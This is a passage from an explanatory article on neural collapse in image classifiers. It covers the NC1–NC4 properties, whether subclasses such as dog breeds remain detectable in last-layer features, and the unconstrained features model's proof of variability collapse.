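# Neural collapse and whether classifiers keep subclasses inside a class

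## Neural collapse and the question of subclasses

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears in the final layers of an image classifier when training continues long after the classifier has stopped making mistakes on its training images. The network's internal representations of all images with the same label converge to almost a single point, and the points for different labels spread out evenly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described and named the pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*.

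A network trained with the label "dog" is never told whether an image shows a poodle, a beagle or a husky. Several research groups have found finer categories of this kind in the last layers of trained networks, even though breeds should be indistinguishable there if all dog images end up at one point.

### A classifier in two parts

An image classifier takes an image $x$ and returns one of $C$ labels. Papyan and colleagues treat it as two functions applied in sequence. The first, the feature map, consists of every layer except the last and turns the image into a list of $p$ numbers, $h(x)$, called the features. The second is the last layer, which is linear and receives only $h(x)$. For each label $c$, it has a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, and it computes the score $\langle w_c, h(x)\rangle + b_c$. The classifier returns the label with the highest score.

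Training adjusts the weights of both parts on a set of labelled images. The training error counts the images the network mislabels. The training loss is a finer measure, usually cross-entropy, which converts the scores to probabilities and adds the negative logarithm of the probability of each image's correct label. A dog classified as "dog" with probability 0.9 is not an error, but it adds about 0.105 to the loss, compared with 0.001 at probability 0.999. The loss can therefore keep falling after the error reaches zero. Papyan and colleagues call this period the terminal phase of training. They date its start from 99.9% training accuracy (99.6% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs), because a few images with incorrect labels in the training set can stop a network from reaching 100%.

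In a classifier with the labels "dog", "cat" and "horse", poodle and beagle are subclasses of the superclass "dog". The class mean $\mu_{dog}$ is the average feature vector of all training images labelled "dog", whatever the breed, and the global mean $\mu_G$ is the average over all training images. The total spread of the features is exactly the sum of the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ and the between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$. The first measures how far images lie from their own class mean, in every direction, and the second measures how far the class means lie from the global mean. Because poodles and beagles share the label "dog", any difference between them is part of $\Sigma_W$.

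### What collapses

Neural collapse consists of four properties that features and classifier approach together as training proceeds.

- NC1, variability collapse: the features of each class gather at their class mean, $\Sigma_W \to 0$.
- NC2, equally spaced means: measured from the global mean, all class means come to have the same length, and every pair comes to form the same angle, with $\cos(\mu_c-\mu_G,\ \mu_{c'}-\mu_G) \to -\frac{1}{C-1}$ for $c \neq c'$.
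- NC3, alignment: each weight vector comes to point along its own class mean, $w_c \propto \mu_c - \mu_G$, with one common factor for all classes.
- NC4, nearest class mean: the output becomes the label whose class mean lies closest to the image's features, $\arg\max_c\,(\langle w_c,h\rangle+b_c) \to \arg\min_c \|h-\mu_c\|$.

For dog, cat and horse, NC2 describes three arrows of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with cosine $-1/2$. With equally many images per class, the centred means add up to zero. If they are scaled to length one, the inner product of any one of them with the sum of all $C$ is $1 + (C-1)\cos\theta = 0$, so $\cos\theta = -1/(C-1)$. The angle is about 96 degrees for ten classes and just over 90 degrees for a thousand. For any $C$, this is the largest angle that $C$ vectors can all make with one another. The arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame.

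Papyan and colleagues prove that if NC1 and NC2 hold exactly, the best last layer for those features must also satisfy NC3 and NC4. When the weight vectors point along class means of equal length, the class with the highest score is also the class with the nearest mean.

Whether a classifier keeps subclasses depends on NC1. Papyan and colleagues measure it with the ratio $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^\dagger)/C$, where $\Sigma_B^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, an inverse restricted to the directions in which the class means differ. The ratio is small when images of the same class scatter little compared with the distances between classes. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that the within-to-between ratio runs from about 0.0001 on handwritten digits to above 1 on the hardest ImageNet setting.

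Ten class means span at most nine directions, while the features of a common network such as ResNet-18 have 512 dimensions. Because the NC1 ratio is restricted to the directions the class means span, scatter in the other 503 leaves it unchanged. A breed difference at right angles to all the class means could therefore be large and the ratio still tiny, although $\Sigma_W$ itself would not be near zero. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) reports such an arrangement in a model trained to match images of organisms with their taxonomic names, with variation inside a species at right angles to the differences between species. The paper takes this as a sign that the model did not collapse.

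### The conflict

If NC1 held exactly, every dog in the training set would have the same $h$. Any computation using only $h$ would then give the same answer for a poodle as for a beagle, so it could not recover the breed.

The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) concludes that when a trained network collapses, "all other information of the class is suppressed". On this account, the network assigns one code word to each class, with a severe loss of the information needed for tasks such as segmenting or generating images. This is the strong reading of neural collapse. It fits an older idea, the information bottleneck, in which training maximises $I(z;y) - \beta I(x;z)$, so that the features $z$ carry as much information as possible about the label $y$ and as little as possible about the image $x$. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural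 Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) draws the same connection. The textbook acknowledges in a footnote that the features of a cross-entropy classifier in its own experiment still occupied more than one dimension per class, but adds that they may collapse to one with more training.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) take the opposite position in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* They accept that collapse happens but argue that the small remaining variation still accurately reflects the structure of the input images. Their main evidence is a network trained on ten image classes merged into five labels, whose features still formed ten groups. They also cite Sohoni and colleagues, who reported in 2020 that subclasses often form separate clusters in the last layer, though in networks that had not necessarily collapsed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect appeared in ResNet and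 DenseNet networks but not in VGG networks.

The two positions can both sound right because NC1 describes a limit, and it measures the variation within classes relative to the distance between them. In an invented example, the class means lie at distance 1 from the global mean, the averages for poodles and beagles are 0.001 apart, and the dogs of each breed scatter by 0.0001 around their breed's average. The within-class variance is then less than a millionth of the between-class variance, which counts as collapse by any standard, but a flat boundary still separates the breeds almost perfectly. If the scatter rises to 0.01, collapse is much less advanced, but the breeds overlap so heavily that the best possible boundary sorts only about 52% of dogs correctly. The amount of remaining variation therefore doesn't determine whether the breeds can be separated, which also depends on how that variation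 is arranged.

### Present, clustered, used

"The network keeps the breeds" can mean that breed can be read from the features (present), that the features of each breed form a separate group that can be found without breed labels (clustered), or that the network's output depends on breed (used). If the features varied smoothly from one breed to another with no gaps, breed could be present but not clustered. Two clusters of dogs can also get the output "dog" with exactly the same scores, in which case breed is clustered but not used.

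The standard test for whether information is present in a network's features is the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced. A probe is a new linear classifier fitted to the features at some layer of a frozen network. Its labels need not be the training labels, so one can train a network on "dog" and probe it for breed. Because a probe can multiply small differences by large weights, it can find a breed gap of 0.001.

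High probe accuracy means little without a comparison. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a network with random, untrained weights on handwritten digits, and the test error fell from 8% on the raw input to 2% on the random features. Some of a probe's accuracy may therefore not come from the network's training. A probe with many weights can also memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this memorisation using ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that a probe could succeed only by remembering words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its score on real parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

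Memorisation is easier to rule out with images, because a test photograph, unlike a word, has not appeared in training, and random breed labels could not carry over to it. But NC1 concerns training images, and researchers disagree on whether collapse extends to new ones. Yang and colleagues recount that Hui and colleagues concluded it does not, while Galanti and colleagues found that it does. A probe that predicts breed from new images may therefore be using features that never collapsed.

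A linear probe that fails to find breed is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because the features may still encode breed nonlinearly.

### Clusters need a control

One can test whether subclasses are clustered by hiding the breed labels and running a clustering method, usually k-means, on the features of all dogs. The researcher picks a number of groups, say two. The method places two centres, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It will return two groups from any cloud of distinct points, even a perfectly round one, so finding two clusters among the dogs is almost no evidence that the subclasses are clustered. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) notes more generally that many clustering algorithms return clusters whether or not the data have any.

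One control is to bring back the breed labels and count how many dogs fall in the right group. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so the researcher takes the better of the two possible matchings between clusters and breeds, and the score can never drop below 50%. Even a high score does not show that the breeds form separate groups. If the dogs form one long oval cloud with poodles towards one end and beagles towards the other, k-means will cut the oval across the middle and recover the breeds fairly well, though there is no empty space between them. Breed is then the main direction of variation within a single cloud.

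A second control addresses that gap. *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis* (2022) compares the data with artificial points from a single Gaussian (a bell-shaped cloud) with the same mean and covariance. Real data that form one oval cloud would look much like these points, but data in two separate groups would not. However, skewed data or a few outliers can also depart from a Gaussian, as *Clustering strategy and method selection* points out, and a significant result does not validate each cluster. A reply in a dispute over psychiatric subtypes, *Response to: Significance and stability of deep learning-based identification of subtypes within major psychiatric disorders* (2022), calls the search for a "no clusters" model futile because there is no universal definition of a cluster. That objection matters more for psychiatric patients, whose true subtypes are unknown, than for dogs,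 whose breeds are on record.

The t-SNE plots that many papers use to show features are a poor substitute for either control. They are two-dimensional maps meant to keep near neighbours near. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that one cannot infer from such a plot how strongly the data cluster, and gives examples in which one cannot even tell whether clusters exist. One reason is that adding the same constant to all squared distances leaves the plot unchanged, so points at nearly equal distances from one another can look as grouped as points with real gaps between them.

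### Whether the output depends on the subclass

Neither a probe nor a clustering method tests whether the network uses subclass information. At the last layer, the geometry partly answers this question. If NC3 holds, every weight vector lies in the span of the class means, so a difference between breeds that is orthogonal to that span doesn't change any class score. In earlier layers, however, a network may well use a poodle's curls to classify an image as "dog", even if no trace of the curls remains at the last layer.

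Testing whether a network uses the information in its features requires changing those features and watching the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a vision transformer trained to count black shapes on a grid. This kind of network keeps one vector for each image patch and an extra summary vector that gathers information from the whole image. They copied a shape's vector from one image into the network's processing of another image with a different count. In the middle layers, this could flip the predicted count, although probes could decode the count from those vectors only weakly. In the final layers, probes could decode it with over 90% accuracy, but copying the vectors no longer changed the prediction. In this experiment, then, how well probes could decode the count did not show whether the network used those vectors to predict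 it. The experiment covered only one small network on synthetic images, and the count was its training label, not a hidden subclass.

Another test removes the information a probe has found and measures how the network's performance changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts that Elazar and colleagues did this for language models in 2021 and found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily show how much the information matters to the task. The removal has to take out all of the breed information and nothing else, because losing other information could also make the network fail.

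## The first measurements: 480 image classifiers trained past zero error

Papyan and colleagues identified the four properties in one large experiment. They used seven standard collections of labelled images: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes), STL-10 (larger photographs in 10 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). They trained three kinds of convolutional network, whose layers scan an image for local patterns, on each collection. VGG networks pass the image through one layer after another. ResNets add shortcuts that carry the signal past a few layers at a time. In DenseNets, each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers in its block.

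Within each dataset, every class had the same number of training images. To balance or shrink the larger datasets, the researchers drew 5,000 images per class from MNIST, 4,600 from SVHN and 600 from ImageNet, roughly half of those available in ImageNet. They did not use data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly cropping, flipping or otherwise altering images during training. Each network was therefore trained on the same images in every epoch (one pass through the training set).

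They minimised cross-entropy by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small batch of images and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. They added momentum, which carries part of the previous step into each new one, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights towards zero. Training lasted 350 epochs, or 300 on ImageNet, and they twice divided the learning rate (the size of the steps) by ten.

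They trained each pairing of network and dataset at 25 learning rates, or 10 on ImageNet, which gave 450 networks on the six smaller datasets and 30 on ImageNet, 480 in all. The published curves describe only the network with the best test accuracy in the final epoch from each of the 21 pairings. They therefore don't show how collapse depends on the learning rate or, because every run used SGD, whether it also happens with other optimizers.

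### How far the ratio fell

Papyan and colleagues computed the NC1 ratio on the training images at selected epochs. The ratio fell as training went on and kept falling well after the networks had stopped making errors. They published the values only as curves on a logarithmic scale. The range given earlier, from about 0.0001 on MNIST to above 1 on ImageNet, comes from *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, which estimates the values from those curves.

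Those values are easier to interpret if the class means are equally spaced, as NC2 requires. Let $r$ be their distance from the global mean, and let $v$ be the within-class variance added up over the $C-1$ directions that the class means span. The between-class variance is then $r^2/(C-1)$ in each of these directions, and the ratio simplifies:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^\dagger)}{C} = \frac{C-1}{C}\cdot\frac{v}{r^2}.$$

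With ten classes and a ratio of 0.0001, a typical image lies about $0.01r$ from its class mean, counting only those nine directions. When there are a thousand classes and the ratio is 1, it lies about as far from its class mean as the class mean lies from the global mean, which is not collapse in any ordinary sense. The classes can still be easy to tell apart because the scatter is spread over 999 directions. If the scatter is equal in all of them, its standard deviation in any one direction is about $r/32$, and two class means lie about $1.41r$ apart, which is about 45 standard deviations. A network with a ratio of 1 can therefore label nearly all of its training images correctly.

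More recently, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers for 300 epochs, using a squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy. The NC1 ratio in the last hidden layer, averaged over ten runs, fell from 1.25 before training to 0.004 on MNIST, from 2.85 to 0.002 on FashionMNIST, from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10, and from 48.1 to 0.0013 on CIFAR-100.

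### Incomplete collapse on ImageNet

*Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* takes the ImageNet value as evidence that variability collapse does not happen on large, hard datasets. It supports this with a different measure, the typical distance of a class's features from their mean, divided by the length of that mean. A ResNet-18 gave 0.00075 on MNIST. For ImageNet the paper gives 0.3285, which it attributes to a 2024 study by Cui and colleagues. The measure takes the length of a class mean from the origin, not from the global mean, so a large component common to all classes would make it understate the scatter relative to the distances between classes. Even so, the ImageNet value is more than 400 times the MNIST value, a gap that is hard to dismiss.

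The paper offers two explanations. One is the difficulty of the task, which grows with the number of classes and the number and complexity of the images. The other is the way networks are ordinarily trained. Engineers usually stop training when accuracy on held-out images stops improving, long before collapse could finish, and augmentation keeps adding variation within each class. The second explanation cannot account for the curves of Papyan and colleagues, who trained for 300 epochs without augmentation. Difficulty probably matters, but it doesn't determine the order of the datasets by itself. In the networks of Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, CIFAR-100 ended with a ratio about 26 times smaller than CIFAR-10, although it has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images in each.

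ImageNet is therefore a weak test of the strong reading of neural collapse. If a probe finds dog breeds in the last layer of an ImageNet network trained on coarser labels, the network may not have collapsed very far. A convincing case against the strong reading needs a network that still keeps its subclasses when its measured variability is small.

### What the ratio leaves out

Subclasses can remain even when the NC1 ratio is very small, because the ratio does not measure differences at right angles to the class means.

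Two classes have their means at $(5,0)$ and $(-5,0)$. Each consists of two subclasses of equal size, one centred 0.01 above the class mean and the other 0.01 below it. The individual points scatter around their subclass centre with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each coordinate. The global mean is the origin, and the covariances are

$$\Sigma_B=\begin{pmatrix}25&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_W=\begin{pmatrix}0.000001&0\\0&0.000101\end{pmatrix}.$$

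The lower right entry of $\Sigma_W$ is $0.01^2$ from the subclass offsets plus $0.001^2$ from the noise. The pseudoinverse of $\Sigma_B$ has $1/25$ in the upper left corner and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by it removes the vertical variance. That leaves $0.000001/25$, and dividing by the number of classes, two, gives an NC1 ratio of $2\times10^{-8}$, thousands of times smaller than the value for MNIST.

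A simpler measure is the ratio of the total variances, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B)$. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) compares a squared-distance ratio of this kind with the pseudoinverse version, which it calls "fuzziness", and notes that the simpler one ignores the covariance structure. The trace ratio includes the vertical direction and is $0.000102/25$, or about $4\times10^{-6}$, which is two hundred times larger than the NC1 ratio but still tiny.

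The subclass centres are 0.02 apart, which is 20 standard deviations of the noise, so position along the horizontal axis separates the subclasses with an error rate far below one in a billion.

| Arrangement inside each class | NC1 ratio | Trace ratio | Gap between subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclasses 0.01 above and below the mean | $2\times10^{-8}$ | $4\times10^{-6}$ | 20 standard deviations |
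| Subclasses 1 above and below the mean | $2\times10^{-8}$ | $0.04$ | 2,000 standard deviations |
| Subclasses 0.01 left and right of the mean | $2\times10^{-6}$ | $4\times10^{-6}$ | 20 standard deviations |
| One oval cloud with the same covariance as the first row | $2\times10^{-8}$ | $4\times10^{-6}$ | no subclasses |

Moving the subclasses a hundred times further apart does not change the NC1 ratio, because they move at right angles to the line between the class means. Placing the offset along that line raises the ratio a hundredfold, but the ratio is still small enough to count as collapse. The trace ratio does change with the wider gap in the second row, but it is no better at detecting subclasses. The first and last rows have identical covariance matrices even though only one of them has subclasses, so no number calculated from $\Sigma_W$ and $\Sigma_B$ alone can distinguish them.

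The example shows only what is possible. Testing whether real networks arrange their remaining variation this way requires subclass labels, a clustering test or some other way to look inside the classes.

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto also examined the remaining variation by splitting the images of each class into two random halves. They computed the correlations between hidden units in each half and compared summaries of the two correlation patterns. A correlation rescales the variation of each unit to a common size, so even very small variation counts in full. As the NC1 ratio fell, the difference between the halves grew to between 14 and 242 times its initial value. The features inside a class kept changing while their total variance shrank. But the growing difference between random halves means the correlation pattern became less reproducible, which stable subclasses would not be expected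 to cause. The researchers call their evidence preliminary. They also found that many units had stopped responding to whole classes, which distorts correlations. Removing the most affected units weakened the trend but did not eliminate it.

### From training images to new ones

Papyan and colleagues computed the NC1 ratio on training images, but they argued that collapse also has benefits on new images. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 pairings, with a median gain of about 0.35 percentage points. It fell for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and for ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet, where DenseNet dropped from 65.04% to 62.38%. The networks also became harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to an image. These improvements occurred as collapse advanced, but that does not establish that collapse caused them.

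They measured one part of neural collapse, NC4, on test images, and found that the classifier's label increasingly matched the nearest class mean from the training set. A test image can lie far from every class mean and still get the label of the nearest one, so this agreement does not require test images to gather at the means.

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) asked whether new images collapse too. Their definitions fix the number of training images and let training time go to infinity. A training procedure shows train collapse if all training images of a class converge to one point. It shows strong test collapse if new images converge to the point of their correct class (strictly, the most probable class given the image). Weak test collapse requires only that every new image converge to one of the class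 points, possibly the wrong one.

Strong test collapse is an unrealistic requirement. Its definition covers training sets of every size, so even a network trained on ten images would have to place every new image at the right point, and its features would be enough to classify every image correctly. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, because layers added to any trained classifier can replace its features with a code for the predicted label, which puts every image at one of $C$ points. Hui and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this result, since it would have to map a continuous range of images to a few points.

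They tested this on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 with ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks, again using SGD without augmentation, and trained until the loss was below 0.00001. They say they follow the procedure of Papyan and colleagues exactly, but their formula is the trace ratio, not the pseudoinverse version. Variance on test images did not become negligible in any setting and stayed far above the variance on training images. Variance on training images approached zero except on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. Because the trace ratio counts variance in all directions, some of what remained may be perpendicular to the class means, where the NC1 ratio would not include it.

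### Why Galanti and colleagues reached a different answer

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, concluded that collapse does extend to new images, and even to classes that were absent from training. Their measure compares two classes at a time. For classes $i$ and $j$, with total feature variances $\mathrm{Var}_i$ and $\mathrm{Var}_j$, the class-distance normalized variance is

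$$V_{ij}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_i+\mathrm{Var}_j}{2\,\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2}.$$

Like the trace ratio, it counts variance in every direction. They proved a bound that links its value on new images to its value on training images: with high probability,

$$V_{ij}^{\text{new}}\le\left(V_{ij}^{\text{train}}+B\right)(1+A)^2.$$

$A$ and $B$ reflect how far the averages over the training images can differ from the true averages. If the class means stay well apart, both typically shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training images per class. With enough images, a small value on the training set therefore implies a small value on new images.

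Galanti and colleagues trained convolutional networks, with and without shortcut connections, on between 5 and 60 classes from four image datasets. During training, the measure fell on both the training images and test images from the same classes. They found the same pattern with the pseudoinverse ratio, so the choice of formula does not explain the disagreement with Hui and colleagues.

The two groups disagree mostly because they define collapse differently. Galanti and colleagues count it as collapse when the scatter on new images falls and the gap to the training set closes as the data grow. Hui and colleagues require the scatter to vanish with a fixed amount of data, and they object to the earlier paper on this ground. The mathematics is compatible with both findings. Even if training drives $V_{ij}^{\text{train}}$ to zero on a fixed set of images, the bound still allows a scatter of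 $B(1+A)^2$ on new images, and more epochs need not reduce it. More images can reduce it, as Hui and colleagues observed when they enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set of a ResNet-18 in steps from 12,500 to 50,000 images. Variance on test images fell, while variance on training images at the end of training rose. They expect the rise to disappear with unlimited training time.

Collapse carries over to test data only in the sense that new images gather more tightly around their class means as training proceeds. They don't end up at a point, and the scatter that remains could contain information about subclasses, such as the breed.

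### New classes, transfer and subclasses

Galanti and colleagues' result concerns new classes, not subclasses within a training class. Their theory assumes that the training classes and the new ones are random draws from the same population of classes. If a network learns from enough classes, the images of a new class should also gather around their own mean. The measured scatter on new classes fell as the number of training classes grew, but on three of the four collections it stayed well above the scatter on the training classes. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, describes a later version of the argument that bounds the error on new tasks by the scatter of the training classes plus other terms.

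Poodles and beagles under the label "dog" do not fit that assumption because they are not new draws. The network has seen both, and training has rewarded it for giving them the same answer. Tight scatter would also mean something different here. If the poodles gathered at one point and the beagles at another, the network would perfectly preserve the distinction between the breeds. In the two-dimensional example, $V$ is about $10^{-6}$ between the two classes and 0.005 between the two subclasses of one class. By this measure both levels have collapsed, each to its own set of means, which is why the subclasses are easy to find. Applied to pairs of subclasses, $V$ therefore gives the information that the NC1 ratio lacks, but computing it requires the subclass labels.

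Hui and colleagues came closer to the subclass question with a thought experiment. They imagined grouping the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10 into five "animals" and five "objects", then training a network on the two new labels. If the features of new images collapsed exactly to two points, a classifier using those features could give at most two different answers, so its accuracy on the ten original classes could not exceed 20%. This limit depends on exact collapse. With the geometry of the two-dimensional example, the variance would be negligible, but the accuracy could still be nearly perfect.

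They then ran a similar experiment with four kinds of vehicle and four kinds of animal from CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 learned to tell vehicles from animals on 20,000 images. They saved the network at various stages of this training, and from each saved version they trained a new network to distinguish all eight classes, using 10,000 other images. The versions that had collapsed further led to lower test accuracy. A small fully connected network, trained first to tell odd digits from even ones and then to distinguish all ten, gave the same result.

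This is evidence that long training on coarse labels can make a network a worse starting point for learning finer ones. It is weaker evidence about what the last layer contains, because Hui and colleagues retrained the whole network in the second stage and the result depends on all of its layers. They did not report linear probes because these transferred much worse. The more collapsed versions had presumably also trained for longer, so collapse itself may not have caused the harm.

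The two groups' results on this point are closer than their conclusions suggest. Galanti and colleagues found that smaller learning rates tended to produce less scatter on the training classes but more on new classes, and generally worse accuracy when a new classifier had only a few examples of each new class. They attributed this to overfitting to the training classes. In their runs with a falling learning rate, performance on new classes also peaked partway through training and then declined a little.

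### Which images a subclass claim is about

The findings of Hui and colleagues support the earlier caution about probes on test photographs. A successful probe on those photographs shows that the features can be used to recognise breeds in new images, but not that breed differences survived variability collapse on the training images. Results on training images don't settle what happens on new photographs either, because a breed difference that has vanished from the training features may still be present in the features of new photographs.

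Test images keep the probe from succeeding by memorising individual dogs, but so do training images held out from the probe. One can fit the probe to half of the network's training images and score it on the other half. The network cannot have memorised breed labels, because it never received any, and every image in the comparison belongs to the set on which the NC1 ratio was small. Running the same probe on test images as well would show how much of its accuracy depends on features that had not collapsed.

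## Why identical features are optimal when features are free to move

Papyan and colleagues proved that NC3 and NC4 follow once NC1 and NC2 hold, but they took NC1 itself from their measurements. The usual explanation for NC1 comes from a simplified model, the unconstrained features model, which Mixon, Parshall and Pi introduced in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020). It removes every layer except the last and lets the optimizer move each training image's feature vector anywhere, independently of the others. The justification is that a large network can fit almost any function to its training images, so its earlier layers could in principle produce whatever features suit the last layer best.

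Zhu, Ding and colleagues, in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, study a version close to ordinary training. With $C$ classes of $n$ images each, the optimizer chooses the features $h_{c,i}$, the classifier weights $W$ (one row $w_c$ per class) and the constants $b$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{Cn}\sum_{c,i}\ell(Wh_{c,i}+b,\,c)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_{c,i}\|h_{c,i}\|^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\|b\|^2.$$

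The first term is the average cross-entropy loss. The others are penalties on the squared size of the classifier, the features and the constants.

Engineers normally apply weight decay to the weights of every layer. The model has no earlier layers, so it penalises the features instead. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is a fair substitute because the size of the weights limits how large the features can become. They also trained ResNet-18 networks both ways, and collapse looked similar. On MNIST, test accuracy was 99.57% with the feature penalty and 99.60% with ordinary weight decay. On CIFAR-10, it was 77.92% and 78.42% respectively.

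### The proof in two steps

For any classifier and any set of features, replacing the features of all dogs with their mean $\bar h$ cannot worsen either of the two parts of the objective that depend on the features.

The loss cannot rise because cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, and the scores are linear in the features. For a convex function, the value at an average is never higher than the average of the values. This is Jensen's inequality, and here it gives

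$$\ell(W\bar h+b,\,\text{dog})\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_i \ell(Wh_i+b,\,\text{dog}).$$

The feature penalty falls, because the average squared length of a set of vectors is the squared length of their mean plus their variance:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\|h_i\|^2=\|\bar h\|^2+\frac1n\sum_i\|h_i-\bar h\|^2.$$

Averaging removes the last term. This strictly lowers the objective unless all dogs already had the same features, so a solution in which their features differ can't be optimal.

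For any fixed classifier, the objective is strictly convex in the features, so it has exactly one optimal set of features, in which all examples of a class have the same features. Variability collapse therefore holds wherever the gradient is zero, not just at the global minimum. This is true for any class sizes and any number of feature dimensions.

The rest of neural collapse is harder to prove. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the classes are equally large and there are at least as many feature dimensions as classes, every global minimum also has the equally spaced means and aligned weights of NC2 and NC3. They also prove that if there are more dimensions than classes, every local minimum is global, and every other point with zero gradient is a saddle, from which some direction leads downhill.

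### Directions the classifier ignores

Suppose a poodle has the features $(1, 0.5)$, a beagle has $(1, -0.5)$, and the weight vector for "dog" is $(1, 0)$. Both dogs get a score of 1. If both move to their mean, $(1, 0)$, the score is still 1, but the sum of their squared norms falls from 2.5 to 2. If the other weight vectors also have a second coordinate of 0, the move reduces the feature penalty without changing the loss.

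When a breed difference affects the scores, the loss itself favours giving the breeds the same features. If the score for "dog" in a two-class problem exceeds the other score by 3 for poodles and by 1 for beagles, the losses are 0.049 and 0.313, which average 0.181. If both margins were 2, the loss would be 0.127.

The proof therefore relies on both the loss and the norm penalty. The loss acts against variation that changes the scores, but only the norm penalty removes variation that doesn't affect them. Once the weight vectors align with the class means, the directions that don't affect the scores are the same ones that the NC1 ratio excludes.

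Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2023), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, derive how fast within-class variation disappears. They use squared error instead of cross-entropy, let the features follow the gradient in infinitely small steps, and keep the classifier at its optimum for the current features. The total within-class variance then shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\lambda_H t}$, where $\lambda_H$ is the strength of the penalty on the features and $t$ is the training time. If $\lambda_H$ is zero but the classifier still has a penalty, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance continues to fall. But their equations imply that scatter lying entirely at right angles to the class means then keeps its original size, and the ratio falls only because the class means move further apart. The gap between poodles and beagles can therefore stay the same size while the ratio goes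 to zero.

Tirer and colleagues also changed the weight decay of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, separately for the last layer and for the layers that produce the features. Removing weight decay from the feature layers left the network further from collapse, and doubling it there brought the network closer. Changing it in the last layer had a smaller effect. This agrees with the important role of $\lambda_H$ in the theory, but they measured variability with the NC1 ratio, so the experiment does not directly test what happened in the ignored directions.

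A penalty may also be unnecessary if the variation never arises. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing for the study of simple linear models, give an informal derivation for a network with two linear layers, where $W_1$ maps the inputs to features and $W_2$ maps the features to outputs. Training by gradient flow without any penalty leaves the difference $W_1^\top W_1 - W_2W_2^\top$ unchanged. If all weights start close to zero, this difference stays close to zero, so the features can vary only in directions the last layer uses. When the network fits the labels exactly, all dogs have the same output. They must then have the same features too, because any difference in their features would change the output. Nam and colleagues expect something similar to hold approximately in practical networks, which also start from small weights, but they don't prove it.

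### A model without images

The objective includes each example's label but not its image, so exchanging a poodle and a beagle, both labeled "dog", would change nothing. Because the model has no information about which dogs look alike, it cannot predict that two poodles should stay closer together than a poodle and a beagle. It also cannot make predictions about new photographs because, as Mixon and colleagues note, its features exist only for the training set.

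Zhu and colleagues tested whether real networks reach the same end state when the labels have nothing to do with the images. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained ResNet-18 networks and four-layer fully connected networks of different widths. Wide networks reached zero training error and showed neural collapse. Narrower ones made more errors and collapsed less. This supports the view that the labels alone determine the end state, provided the network is large enough to fit them.

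Each random class contained roughly 500 images from each of the ten original classes, so frogs, trucks and ships were in effect its subclasses. The differences between these subclasses became small relative to the distances between the random classes. But Zhu and colleagues reported only the collapse measures and the training error, which do not show whether a probe could still have told frogs from trucks inside a random class. Random labels are also an extreme case because they force a network to separate images that look almost the same, whereas a network that learns the label "dog" can move all poodles together without separating any of them.

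### Features tied to an earlier layer

In a real network, the last layers cannot put each image wherever they like. They receive features from the layers below and apply the same weights to every image. Tirer and colleagues point out that in published experiments the measures of collapse generally stop above zero, whereas in the unconstrained model any positive penalty, however small, makes the collapse exact. They correct this by adding a term that keeps the features $H$ near a fixed set $H_0$, which represents the features of an earlier layer:

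$$\frac{1}{2Cn}\|WH-Y\|^2+\frac{\lambda_W}{2C}\|W\|^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2Cn}\|H\|^2+\frac{\beta}{2Cn}\|H-H_0\|^2.$$

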